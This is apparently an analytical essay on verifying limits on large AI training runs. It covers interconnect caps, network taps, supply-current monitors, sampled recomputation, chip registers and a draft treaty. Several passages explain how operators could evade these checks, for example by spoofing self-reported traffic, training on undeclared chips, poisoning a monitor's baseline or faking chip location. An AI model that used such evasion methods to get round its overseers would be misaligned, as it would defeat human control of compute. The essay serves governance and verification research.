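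If the inspector found no large pretraining job in Texas, at least three explanations would be possible. Anthropic might have delayed the run as it said, it might never have planned to start before January, or the run might be under way at another company's site. The inspector couldn't tell which was true from a visit to Texas, and even simultaneous visits to every site would rule out only the third. Evidence of whether Anthropic originally intended to begin in November would be in its schedules, budgets and messages between employees.

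The cloud suppliers could help to some extent. Anthropic warns in its filing that they may "gain insight" into its computing needs, which suggests they can see a fair amount about how it uses their chips. Amazon could probably tell a verifier whether one job had taken over most of Anthropic's chips at Amazon's sites, but it could not say what Anthropic was doing at Google's or SpaceX's. All three big cloud suppliers also invest in Anthropic and compete with it, so a verifier would have reason to want evidence beyond their statements.

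Anthropic has a better overview than an inspector at one site. It has built software that assigns work to chips across its different suppliers. Forlini describes this as a way to save money and avoid dependence on one supplier, and it is not evidence that Anthropic splits single training runs between suppliers. But the software's records may be the closest thing to a list of all the company's large jobs. A verifier who could read them and confirm that they were complete would learn far more about the delay than by visiting any one building.

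People inside the company may be the most practical source of information for now. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei wants the law to require them at all frontier AI companies. Such evaluators could look at the schedule for the next model, ask the engineers when they had expected to start, and check whether a large job was running at any site. They would depend on Anthropic to show them everything, but hiding a frontier pretraining run from them would require many employees to keep quiet. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular face-to-face interviews with staff because a determined employer might otherwise stop a whistleblower from reaching the verifier.

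## Limits and taps on the network inside a data center

An inspector who tries to work out what a site's chips have been doing depends largely on records that the operator controls. A verifier could instead restrict what the chips can do. An interconnect limit caps the data that can pass between groups of chips, so each group can still serve customers, but the groups can't combine their gradients fast enough to train a large model together. The verifier then has to check the cables and attached devices, but doesn't need to inspect the developer's code or customer data.

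### How low the cap would have to be

Kulp and colleagues introduced the Fixed Set in 2024. It is a small set of chips with fast links to each other that nobody can easily connect to more chips. Scher and Thiergart developed the idea in more detail later that year, using an example of 128 chips with fast internal links and a very slow connection to everything else. They calculated that distributed training would need about 13.1 MB per second and inference about 85 KB per second. They suggested capping the connection at 1 megabit (125 KB) per second, which is about one and a half times what inference needs and a hundredth of what training needs.

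The size of each group matters as well as the cap. If the cap applied only between Google's pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips, a single pod could still perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A group of 128 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. But the groups can't be too small, because developers often serve one large model across dozens of chips.

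A more recent estimate suggests that 1 megabit per second may be too strict for busy chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, consider DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. In conventional training with ten-second steps, they estimate, a group of chips would send and receive about 260 GB per second in total. A rack of 72 chips serving the same model might handle up to 10,000 tokens per second per chip. At two bytes per token, the rack needs

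72 chips × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB per second

Training traffic is about 180,000 times heavier, which leaves plenty of room for a cap between the two. But 1.4 MB per second is more than 11 times the cap that Scher and Thiergart suggested.

Average use is much lighter than this. Google processed roughly 480 trillion tokens a month in 2025 and had about 3 million H100 equivalents late that year. That is about 62 tokens per second per chip, although many of those chips were not serving customers. A cap of 1 megabit per second would probably not restrict chips with average traffic but would constrain the busiest ones.

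### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried the mechanism on real hardware. They connected two servers, each with two NVIDIA A100 chips, and installed a small program on each server to count the data passing between them. They then compared the traffic from several kinds of work.

Conventional training of two language models, with 8 billion and 3.7 billion weights, produced average traffic of 2 to 3 GB per second between nodes, compared with about 10 KB per second for text inference. One alarm was set at 1 MB per second, eight times Scher and Thiergart's cap, and a second at more than 2 GB in an hour.

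Images and video are much larger than text. Generating one image every two seconds produced peaks of about 700 KB per second, which is below the alarm threshold but nearly six times the stricter cap. Video produced less traffic than images because the chips spent longer calculating between bursts. A verifier could probably set one cap for text and a looser one for images, but would then have to know which service each group of chips was providing.

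One test used DiLoCo, in which the nodes trained separately and combined their results only every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The alarm still went off, because each exchange sent a burst of 150 to 200 MB per second across a link that is nearly empty during inference.

The alarm only reports a violation, whereas a hard limit would slow the training. At 2 GB per second, the conventional run would have moved its 10 TB in roughly an hour and a half. At a hard limit of 1 MB per second, the same transfer would take 116 days. The DiLoCo run's 100 GB would take about 28 hours at that limit, making it some 20 times slower than the unrestricted conventional run. With a limit of 1 megabit per second, it would be about 160 times slower.

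The estimate for Covenant-72B, the model trained over ordinary internet connections, is similar. If each participant had to collect the 2 GB updates of 16 others in every round, a round would take about nine hours at 1 megabyte per second, or about 25 times as long as it did. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 200 times as long. These rough figures suggest that it matters a lot whether the limit is a megabit or a megabyte per second. A determined government might accept a 20-fold slowdown, which would stretch a 60-day run to a little over three years, but few would accept a 160-fold slowdown, which would stretch it to 26 years.

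The most serious weakness Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge in the prototype is that the developer's own computers measure and report the traffic, so the developer could report false numbers. They call this version trivial to spoof and suggest it mainly as a voluntary first step within one country. A version used between rival governments would need separate, sealed devices on the cables, or at least secure hardware that authenticates the measurements.

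The monitor covers the main network connection and the links inside each node, but not every channel through which data could leave. It also misses short bursts because it takes a reading only every 15 seconds, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider the total volume over an hour a more reliable signal. Loading a model onto the chips exceeds the limit, even if the model will only serve customers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts or sending all weights through a server that the verifier trusts.

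The prototype used four older chips, whereas production systems use faster chips and split each model in more ways. AI companies also use a large part of their computing for experiments that resemble neither a big training run nor running models for customers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test those experiments, or other uses such as weather simulation. The prototype is good evidence that ordinary pretraining and simple inference look very different on a network, which was already likely from the arithmetic. It is much weaker evidence of how many false alarms a real site would produce.

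### Why the cap has to sit inside each site

A cap on the fiber between sites would be easier to install than thousands of caps inside them, but it would achieve much less. In the earlier example of four sites with 50,000 chips each, if a verifier capped only the links between sites, each site could still train its own model at full speed and pass the limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after about 116 days.

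The cap on traffic between sites would also have to be loose, since it must allow for a whole site's customer traffic. At 10,000 tokens per second per chip and two bytes per token, 50,000 chips could need up to 1 GB per second, or 8 Gbps. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo needed only 0.84 Gbps in the simulation with eight data centers, so a low-communication run of that size would fit well under the cap.

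Between small groups, the same 0.84 Gbps, or about 105 MB per second, is 840 times a cap of 1 megabit per second and 105 times a cap of 1 MB per second. This figure is for a model with 5 billion weights and would be about 20 times higher in the earlier trillion-weight example.

| Traffic | MB per second | Multiple of a 1-megabit cap |
|---|---|---|
| Text inference in the prototype | 0.01 | 0.08 |
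| Inference, Scher and Thiergart's calculation | 0.085 | 0.7 |
| Image generation in the prototype, at its peak | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Busy 72-chip rack serving DeepSeek-R1 | 1.4 | 11 |
| Distributed training, Scher and Thiergart's calculation | 13.1 | 105 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 5 billion weights | 105 | 840 |
| DiLoCo bursts in the prototype | 150–200 | 1,200–1,600 |
| Conventional training in the prototype | 2,000–3,000 | 16,000–24,000 |

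The rows describe groups and models of different sizes, so they only give a sense of scale. They do show why unplugging only the fast cables between racks could fail to prevent training. An ordinary connection of perhaps 100 MB per second would remain. That would severely slow conventional training, but it is almost exactly the capacity that the simulated low-communication run needed.

Some companies already limit outgoing traffic to make it harder for thieves to copy a model's weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention that Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures include such limits. The equipment and experience could help a verifier, but limiting the traffic that leaves a data center doesn't restrict training inside it.

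If bandwidth between small groups of chips is capped, it no longer matters much which site a chip is in, because the delay is the same whether the next group is in the same room or in another state. The 200,000 chips in the example would form about 1,560 groups of 128, and one group working alone would need about 124 years to reach the limit. To combine their work on a model with a trillion weights, the groups would have to exchange gradients of 2 TB each, and sending one at 1 megabit per second takes 185 days.

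Network caps make a visit to one site much more informative. An inspector who confirmed that every chip there sat behind a working cap could conclude that the site was contributing nothing useful to a large pretraining run, wherever the rest of the run was. Power readings, job records and stored weights at one site could not support that conclusion. The inspector would still know nothing about chips at sites without caps.

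### Training within one group

A cap does not prevent training that fits inside a single group. This is probably acceptable for a rule about very large runs, because 128 chips would take far too long to complete one. It matters more if the rule bans all training, or if better methods let developers train a dangerous model with much less computation. In either case, the verifier would need some way to tell what each group was doing.

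The electric current that a chip draws may reveal whether the chip is being used for training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current from outside the chip with a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that fits around a power cable. He recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training, then fitted a statistical model to only the idling and inference, so that it would flag anything that did not resemble this permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five different ways. When training alternated with inference, it detected all 188 episodes of training, typically within three seconds.

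The method works without the operator's own measurements, but it needs an honest recording of permitted work at the start. Kimpson found that if that recording is contaminated, the monitor can miss training without giving any sign that something is wrong, so a verifier would have to supervise the recording closely.

False alarms could also become a problem at a large site. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If a site had 50,000 chips, each with its own monitor, the same rate would produce about 5,700 false alarms an hour. Combining readings from neighboring chips might help, since a training run would normally use many of them at once.

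### Network taps and repeated calculations

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. Enforcing a cap requires measuring only the amount of traffic, but a tap usually lets the verifier check the content as well. The verifier can then answer narrower questions, such as whether a group of chips is running the particular model its operator declared.

Tap placement matters for the same reason as cap placement. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap captures traffic at its own level of the network and on its way to higher levels, but can miss traffic below it. Taps on every link between racks would record all traffic except what stays inside a rack. Taps only on the fiber leaving the site would miss all the training traffic that stays within the site.

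Recording the traffic is not enough, because a developer could label training data as customer requests. The verifier has to check that the outputs really follow from the inputs. It can do so by repeating a random sample of the work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one such design, and a check of inference along those lines would go roughly as follows:

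1. The operator declares which model a group of chips is running.
2. Taps record the requests that enter the group and the answers that leave it. The operator keeps the record but gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of it, so any later change would show.
3. The verifier picks part of the record at random. The operator has to enter that part into a secure computing environment.
4. Computers there run the declared model on the same requests and compare the answers. The verifier receives only the result, in a format that both sides agreed on in advance.

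The operator does not have to show the verifier customers' data or the model's weights. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the two sides also don't have to trust any of the same digital parts of the system. They rely on repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring, and both can inspect the simple analog components.

A fairly small sample can be enough. If a fraction *f* of the answers did not come from the declared model, the chance of finding at least one of them in *n* random checks is

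1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *f* is 1 percent, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding a wrong answer, assuming the verifier can recognize one. Chips sometimes add numbers in a different order, which changes the result very slightly and can lead the model to output a different word. Honest operators therefore fail some exact comparisons. Early prototypes could not clearly distinguish these harmless differences from violations that made up less than about 1 percent of the output.

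Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system of this kind. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with repeated calculations on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The pilot uses DiFR, which compares answers while allowing for small numerical differences. The company is also working on tap design, memory wipes, power analysis and network traffic fingerprinting.

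Amodo has also prototyped interconnect limits. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, it used DPUs, which are network cards with their own processors, to enforce the limits for each tray of a server rack. This is closer to what a verifier needs than software on the developer's machines, because a separate device enforces the limits. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider the work a success, but Amodo's own overview gives no test results for either system.

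Independent attacks on such systems would be more convincing than demonstrations by their builders. Amodo reports that the startup Lucid Computing is now running a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures.

Cryptography might eventually replace the repeated calculations. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system with which a provider commits to one model and then proves that each response came from it. It uses zkSNARKs, short proofs that a calculation was done correctly, which others can check without seeing its secret parts. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. But a proof about a response doesn't show what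 else the chips were doing that day, so a verifier would still have to account for the rest of their time.

### What it would take to slow reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence for interconnect limits concerns pretraining. Reinforcement learning consists mostly of generating answers, which works well under such limits. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge this and leave a full analysis to later work. They also mention LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights and so exchanges much less data.

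Caps and recalculated samples, as the early prototypes implemented them, would probably do little to slow reinforcement learning. The declared chips could do most of the computation, and a much smaller number of undeclared chips could update the weights. A verifier can't safely assume there are no undeclared chips. Past intelligence estimates of other countries' hidden weapons had a median error of about 15 percent, so even if chips are easier to track, 5 percent of a country's computing power might well escape notice.

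At least one further measure would have to work well. The verifier could account for more than 95 percent of the declared chips' computation, for example by measuring how much computing the recorded customer requests should have taken. The 95 percent threshold comes from the estimate of hidden chips. If no more than 5 percent of the declared computation is unexplained, it adds little to what a violator already has from the hidden chips.

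Accounting for the chips' memory would serve the same purpose. The verifier sends a starting number, and the chips use it to generate random-looking data that fills all the memory the declared model does not use. The verifier then asks for randomly chosen pieces of that data. Generating the data takes time, so the chips can reply quickly only if they have stored it. A rack of 100 chips with 192 GB each has 19.2 TB of memory. An undeclared 1 GB model would take up only 0.005 percent of that, so the check has to be extremely precise to rule one out.

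The verifier could also erase the chips' memory every few minutes and reload only the approved model. With the network capped at 100 KB per second, even a 3 GB model would take more than eight hours to bring in, so an unapproved model would be erased before it finished loading. This would be difficult because the verifier would have to erase more than 99.99 percent of a rack's memory each time, including parts that only the manufacturer fully understands.

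Or the verifier could make the repeated calculations much more accurate, so that less than 0.01 percent of the output could differ from the declared model's undetected. That limit is about a hundred times stricter than the 1 percent in early prototypes. Too little useful data would then get out for reinforcement learning as developers now practice it.

Any one of these would probably make training impractical with present methods, but it is harder to say for how long. In principle, training need not use more communication than inference, and developers under a cap would have a strong reason to find methods that use less. Without much help from AI, that research might take a year or more, which could be long enough to build secure monitoring into the chips. But AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so a verifier should not count on having the full year.

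### Inference only, or permitted training too

Researchers disagree about how much of this effort should go into checking inference. Inference-only verification aims to show that the monitored chips are used only to run approved models. Training verification allows some training and checks that it stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) sees growing interest in putting inference first, citing AI 2040, a policy plan that would begin with inference and add verified training later. She wants the work on inference to continue but warns against staking nearly all the technical and political effort on it.

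Beginning with inference makes technical sense because each answer depends only on the request and a fixed set of weights, so a verifier can repeat one answer without repeating any others. A training step depends on all the steps before it and, in a run across several sites, on data from other sites. Lui agrees that training is arguably harder to verify, and Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang state that no technical means of verifying it exists yet.

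The main argument against relying on inference checks alone is that they suit a complete halt to training, but not a cap on the size of runs or a delay of a single run like Anthropic's. Companies and governments might find it easier to accept an agreement that allows some training, including research meant to make models safer. If the available tools can't tell permitted training from forbidden training, negotiators may have to choose between banning all training and trusting the developers.

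Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes starting instead with regular company reports on how they divide their computing between AI research, safety research and outside customers. Independent auditors would check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any restriction short of switching off the chips needs this, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors effectively. Companies would not have to stop training first, but the auditors would need to see every site.

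None of these systems is ready for an agreement today. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The technical checks would then allow data centers to reopen. If so, inference checks would probably allow the first reopenings, and the dispute is about how long it would be before any training could resume.

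The difference between the two approaches is clearest at a site that belongs to a larger, permitted run. Suppose that the developer in the example wants to use all four sites for one run within the limit. Caps on every group would make the run impossible, so the verifier would have to exempt some chips. The caps on the others would still be useful, because they would limit how large the run could get. A chip in the example performs about 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in 60 days, so

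5 × 10²⁶ FLOP / 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP per chip ≈ 96,000 chips

The verifier could leave 24,000 chips uncapped at each site and cap the other 26,000. Then the run could not exceed the limit in 60 days, even if the developer linked all four sites with the fastest fiber available. The verifier would have to know when the run began and restore the caps when it ended.

Checks designed for inference would work poorly at the same site. A verifier who recomputed the declared model's answers would find that the training traffic did not match them and would report a violation. Kimpson's monitor would also raise an alarm, because it flags anything unlike the permitted work in its recording. Adding training to that recording would stop the alarms, but the monitor might then be unable to tell a permitted run from a forbidden one. Proofs of inference would cover the site's answers to customers but would not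 account for the training.

Taps designed for training could do better by recording the gradients or merged updates that arrived at each site from elsewhere, along with those that left. The verifier could repeat some of the site's own steps and then look for the incoming data in the other sites' records. If an update that left site B had the same fingerprint as one that arrived at site A, the two records would confirm each other, even if the data had passed through a storage service on the way. An update with no matching record would suggest a site that the developer had not declared. The verifier would need taps at all four sites and a common format for their records.

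## Counting chips and computation across all sites

If an update arrives at one site and matches no record at the others, somebody is training elsewhere, but the verifier doesn't know where or on how many chips. To find out, the verifier needs a complete list of the developer's chips. Fleet-wide accounting means adding up the chips and computation a developer controls at all sites and explaining how the developer used them. The aim is to show that the total unexplained computation is too little for a forbidden run.

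Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Much of the draft is modeled on nuclear inspections.

### The nuclear precedent

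Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked whether the nuclear material a country had declared was still where it should be. In practice, their job did not include looking for anything else. They regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research center and found the declared material in place. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been working on nuclear weapons for years, both at undeclared sites and in parts of Tuwaitha the IAEA had not been checking.

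The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, expanded the IAEA's focus from declared sites to the whole country. A country that accepts it reports on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories for enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also visit places where the country has declared no nuclear material and interview operators there. The IAEA also uses information from national intelligence agencies. Such information led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea, which refused.

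For a training run split over several sites, the most useful lesson from nuclear inspections is to add up the amounts at all the sites. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, whether it comes from one plant or four. AI chips also resemble nuclear material in that few factories can make the most advanced ones, inspectors can count them, and seals and cameras can show whether anyone has moved them. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA already has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in use.

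The comparison with nuclear material does not hold for computation. If 8 kilograms of plutonium disappear from a plant in March, they are still missing when inspectors weigh the stock in June, whereas a chip used for a forbidden training run in March is still in its rack in June and looks no different. The verifier therefore needs an unbroken record of the chips' activity as well as a count. Enrichment also leaves uranium particles that inspectors can find on a wall years later, but a developer can delete the data that a training run leaves.

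A bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did in 1991, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. The IAEA draws its conclusions country by country, while a training run can use chips in several countries at once.

### The draft agreement

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval. Models that existed before the agreement could be trained further using at most 10²³ FLOP.

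These limits are low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, and the four-site run in the earlier example uses 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit of 10²⁴. Its 200,000 chips would pass that limit in about 83 minutes, and the chips at one site would pass it in five and a half hours. Splitting a run between sites of that size would not keep any site below the limit.

Monitoring begins at the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It also covers any group of chips with more memory than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues explain the 16-chip figure by working back from the limits on training. With favorable settings, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second, so they need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Few individuals own that many chips, and a lower threshold would make the search for clusters even harder.

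Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if more than 25 gigabits per second can pass between the machines, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition matters most for low-communication training, which can need much less than 25 gigabits per second. Under it, several small groups of chips in different towns count as one cluster as soon as they work on the same training run. But a verifier must already know about the shared run to apply the condition, and registration was supposed to reveal that, so the condition is more useful for proving a violation than for finding one.

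Each government would have 120 days to find these clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register. Large data centers could stay where they are, but the chips in small clusters might have to move. The register would list the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and governments would update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified that they had been destroyed, so an owner could not explain a missing chip by claiming it had failed. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to the data center.

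Inspectors would monitor the registered sites continuously, using cameras, power and network measurements, declarations of what the chips were doing, and repeated calculations. They could also impose network caps. If too much doubt remained, the owner would have to switch the chips off. In an ordinary inspection, by contrast, the developer can usually carry on if the result is unclear.

Sensitive sites, such as military data centers, are a possible weak point. Scher and colleagues would allow foreign inspectors less physical access there and rely more on automated checks, so a government that wanted to hide part of a training run would have a reason to call a site sensitive.

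The draft would also ban research on distributed training methods that could let developers build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. The ban might slow further progress, but Google DeepMind and others have already published methods that work across distant sites.

### Accounting for one run over four sites

The earlier limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP makes the accounting easier to show. Suppose the developer with 50,000 chips at each of four sites declares four separate training runs, one per site, of 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP each. Each declared run is under the limit and therefore legal. But if the sites are actually training a single model, that run totals 1.04 × 10²⁷ FLOP, just over twice the limit.

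The verifier begins by listing the chips. Site owners declare the chips they have, the developer declares the chips it uses, and the verifier compares both lists with the sales records of chip makers and server companies. If those companies sold the owners 230,000 chips and the owners declare 200,000, somebody has to account for the other 30,000. Baker and colleagues suggest tracing random samples of chips, rather than every chip, from manufacture to destruction.

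Next, the verifier confirms that the chips are where they should be. Checking 300 randomly chosen serial numbers at a site gives a 95 percent chance of detecting that 1 percent of its chips are missing. Inspectors should visit all four sites on the same day or seal the racks, so that an owner can't show them the same chips twice.

Between visits, the verifier could check the chips' locations remotely. A trusted server sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method could distinguish a chip in Atlanta from one in Wisconsin,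 but probably not chips in neighboring buildings. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

Then the verifier accounts for the chips' time. Over 60 days, 200,000 chips provide 288 million chip-hours, and each hour should belong to a declared job or to idle time. The verifier repeats samples of the declared work and compares the results, while power meters help show whether the chips did anything else. Baker and colleagues list three possible signs of hidden work: the declared jobs seem unnecessarily slow, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of their power use looks wrong.

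None of those signs would appear in this example, because the developer declared all of the training, in the right amounts and at the right sites, so the hours add up. The developer's only false claim is that the four runs are separate. To discover this, the verifier has to match records between the sites.

Each site saves copies of the weights as it trains, and the verifier can take a digital fingerprint of each copy. If the sites share a run, their weights match after every step in synchronous training, or at least partly after each merge in DiLoCo or Decoupled DiLoCo. Four models trained separately will not keep reaching the same weights, so repeated matches would be very strong evidence of a single run. If the developer altered the saved copies to change their fingerprints, the verifier would have to compare the weights themselves in a secure facility or repeat some of the training. Once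 the verifier knows the four sites share a run, it can add up their declared totals and see that the run is over the limit.

The verifier can enforce this limit even if some computation goes unexplained. A forbidden run would need about 48 percent of the four sites' computation, so an unexplained 5 percent would be far too little to hide one. Under the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a forbidden run would need only about 0.1 percent, the work of about 200 of the 200,000 chips. Baker and colleagues expect measurements from outside the chips to have significant margins of error. Accounting alone therefore could not enforce such a low limit at very large sites, and the verifier would also need something like network caps.

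### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues emphasize redundancy more than the draft agreement does. They describe six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, network taps, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each complete layer should be able to verify compliance on its own, so a violator who defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

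Baker and colleagues focus on work that occupies thousands of chips for months, while the draft agreement starts at 16 chips. Baker and colleagues also define a cluster by who controls the chips, so the four sites in the example would count as one cluster even before they shared a run. This avoids the difficulty in the draft's definition, but a verifier would still have to find out who controls the chips.

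They regard inspections to find hidden data centers as only a supplement, partly because developers are getting better at training across many smaller sites. They expect chain-of-custody checks on chips and reports from whistleblowers to remain effective even when training is spread out this way.

The layers that depend on people could be ready soonest. A large training run involves many people who could disclose it. Baker and colleagues counted 1,254 named contributors to Google's first Gemini models and 287 to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff. But a government could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and developers will need fewer people as AI does more of the work. The technical layers would be less vulnerable to these problems, but a determined state could probably get around today's versions. Keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor or tap on every AI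 chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

The inference-first plan in AI 2040 would make the accounting simpler at first. If the rules allow no training, any training at a monitored site is a violation, so the verifier doesn't have to work out which sites share a run or add up their contributions. Once some training resumed, the verifier would have to match records across sites. Under the draft agreement, it would have to do this from the beginning, because the agreement allows monitored training up to 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither approach works for chips the verifier doesn't know about.

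### Large known sites and small hidden ones

The sites that Google and Microsoft have described can support very large training runs, but they are the easier ones to verify. Fairwater's locations are public, its chips came from a few suppliers, and thousands of people have probably helped to build or run it. A verifier could compare the chips with purchase records, install monitoring devices, interview employees and return as often as necessary. The main obstacle is getting the company's permission, which a government could require it to give.

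A verifier can't inspect a site or compare its records without first finding it. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their timetable therefore has monitoring begin on the first day for clusters above 10,000 chips, by day 10 for those above 1,000, and by day 100 for those above 100. Finding the rest could take two years. Most AI chips are in a small number of facilities, so the coalition would register most of the computing power long before it had found most of the clusters.

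Many chips may already be outside official records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is half the number of chips in the four-site example.

Rahman (2026), who also works at MIRI, concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that distributed training weakens rules that apply only to clusters above a certain size. He recommends four countermeasures and rates their effectiveness as follows:

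| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against governments |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |

Rahman rates chip tracking highest overall, but he gives no countermeasure a high rating against governments. His ratings are judgments, not test results.

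A register could help because distributed training is less efficient than training in one place, so it needs more chips, which are harder to gather unnoticed. But a developer could combine registered chips with older, untracked ones, since different types can work together. Limiting the memory of unregistered clusters would restrict the size of the models they could hold. Rahman expects such a limit to make evasion more expensive and complicated, but not impossible. He recommends adding one to the draft agreement, though the draft's definition of a cluster already includes a memory limit.

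Whistleblowers are well suited to the problem because a project spread across many sites needs many people to buy, install and maintain its equipment. The draft agreement would protect them from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. But a program in one country can't easily reach people who work on a secret project for another government, which explains Rahman's low rating. The US Senate has passed a bill that would reward people for reporting illegal exports of AI chips, and Rahman suggests a similar program for unauthorized training runs.

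A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Under the draft agreement, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another country could watch the site and search vehicles that left. A developer could easily move a model's weights elsewhere in that time, but could not remove thousands of chips unnoticed. These inspections would be better at exposing hidden chips than at showing what a known site had been doing. Rahman advises inspecting a suspected network of sites together, because a training run can continue without a few of them. The draft would allow up to 20 challenge inspections per country each year, so a coordinated visit to four sites would use a fifth of them.

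The voting rule is a more serious weakness. The coalition's Executive Council would have to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A suspected violator would have much less control under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, because an inspection there goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

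### How ready the methods are

Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and found that those most needed for an international treaty are also the least mature. For the four-site example, his ratings suggest that a verifier could list and locate the chips well before anyone could reliably account for what they had done:

| Task | Method | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| List the chips | Chip register | Near term |
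| Confirm their location | Physical inspection | Usable now |
| Confirm their location | Software that measures signal delay | Near term |
| Account for their time | Cloud providers' records | Usable now |
| Account for their time | Meters built into the chips | Needs research and development |
| Check the declared training | Proof of training | Needs research and development |

In proof of training, the developer regularly saves the weights and a record of the data used, and the verifier repeats some of the training steps between saves. Meters built into the chips would count their operations directly. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such features, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips had them. By then, more countries might be able to make advanced chips, in which case a register that relied on a few factories would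 miss more chips. Scher and colleagues would station inspectors at the sites in the meantime.

Monitoring could also become much more invasive as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart warned that distributed training could already force inspectors to watch fairly small sites, and more efficient algorithms add to the problem. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the monitoring threshold has to fall just as fast to provide the same protection. It would drop from 16 chips to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than 1 after three. Scher and colleagues consider it unacceptable to monitor ordinary people's computers, even if it were possible, and this is a large part of their case for restricting research. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can hold back a fixed level of ability forever, and see it more as a way to gain time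 to prepare defenses.

According to Ansari, Kryś and colleagues also argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that even after a verifier finds a decentralized run, there may be no central point that a regulator can shut down. They also think it would be hard to notice that a customer had split a run among several cloud providers if the providers did not share information. According to Rahman, they did not evaluate countermeasures. Their paper is a good reason to take these risks seriously, but it does not show that a well-designed register or whistleblower program would fail.

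### Access across companies and borders

Sharing information between providers would matter even if every site were large and well known. If four cloud companies owned the sites in the example, the verifier would need a way to recognize the same customer at all four, job records in a common format, and fingerprints of the weights from every site. The companies compete and have promised their customers confidentiality, so governments would probably have to require this cooperation by law.

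The companies would not have to reveal everything. A fingerprint can show that two sets of weights match without disclosing them. For closer comparisons, the verifier could use the same kind of secure computers used to repeat calculations. Baker and colleagues also consider using AI systems as auditors, since the verifier could erase an auditor's memory after each inspection.

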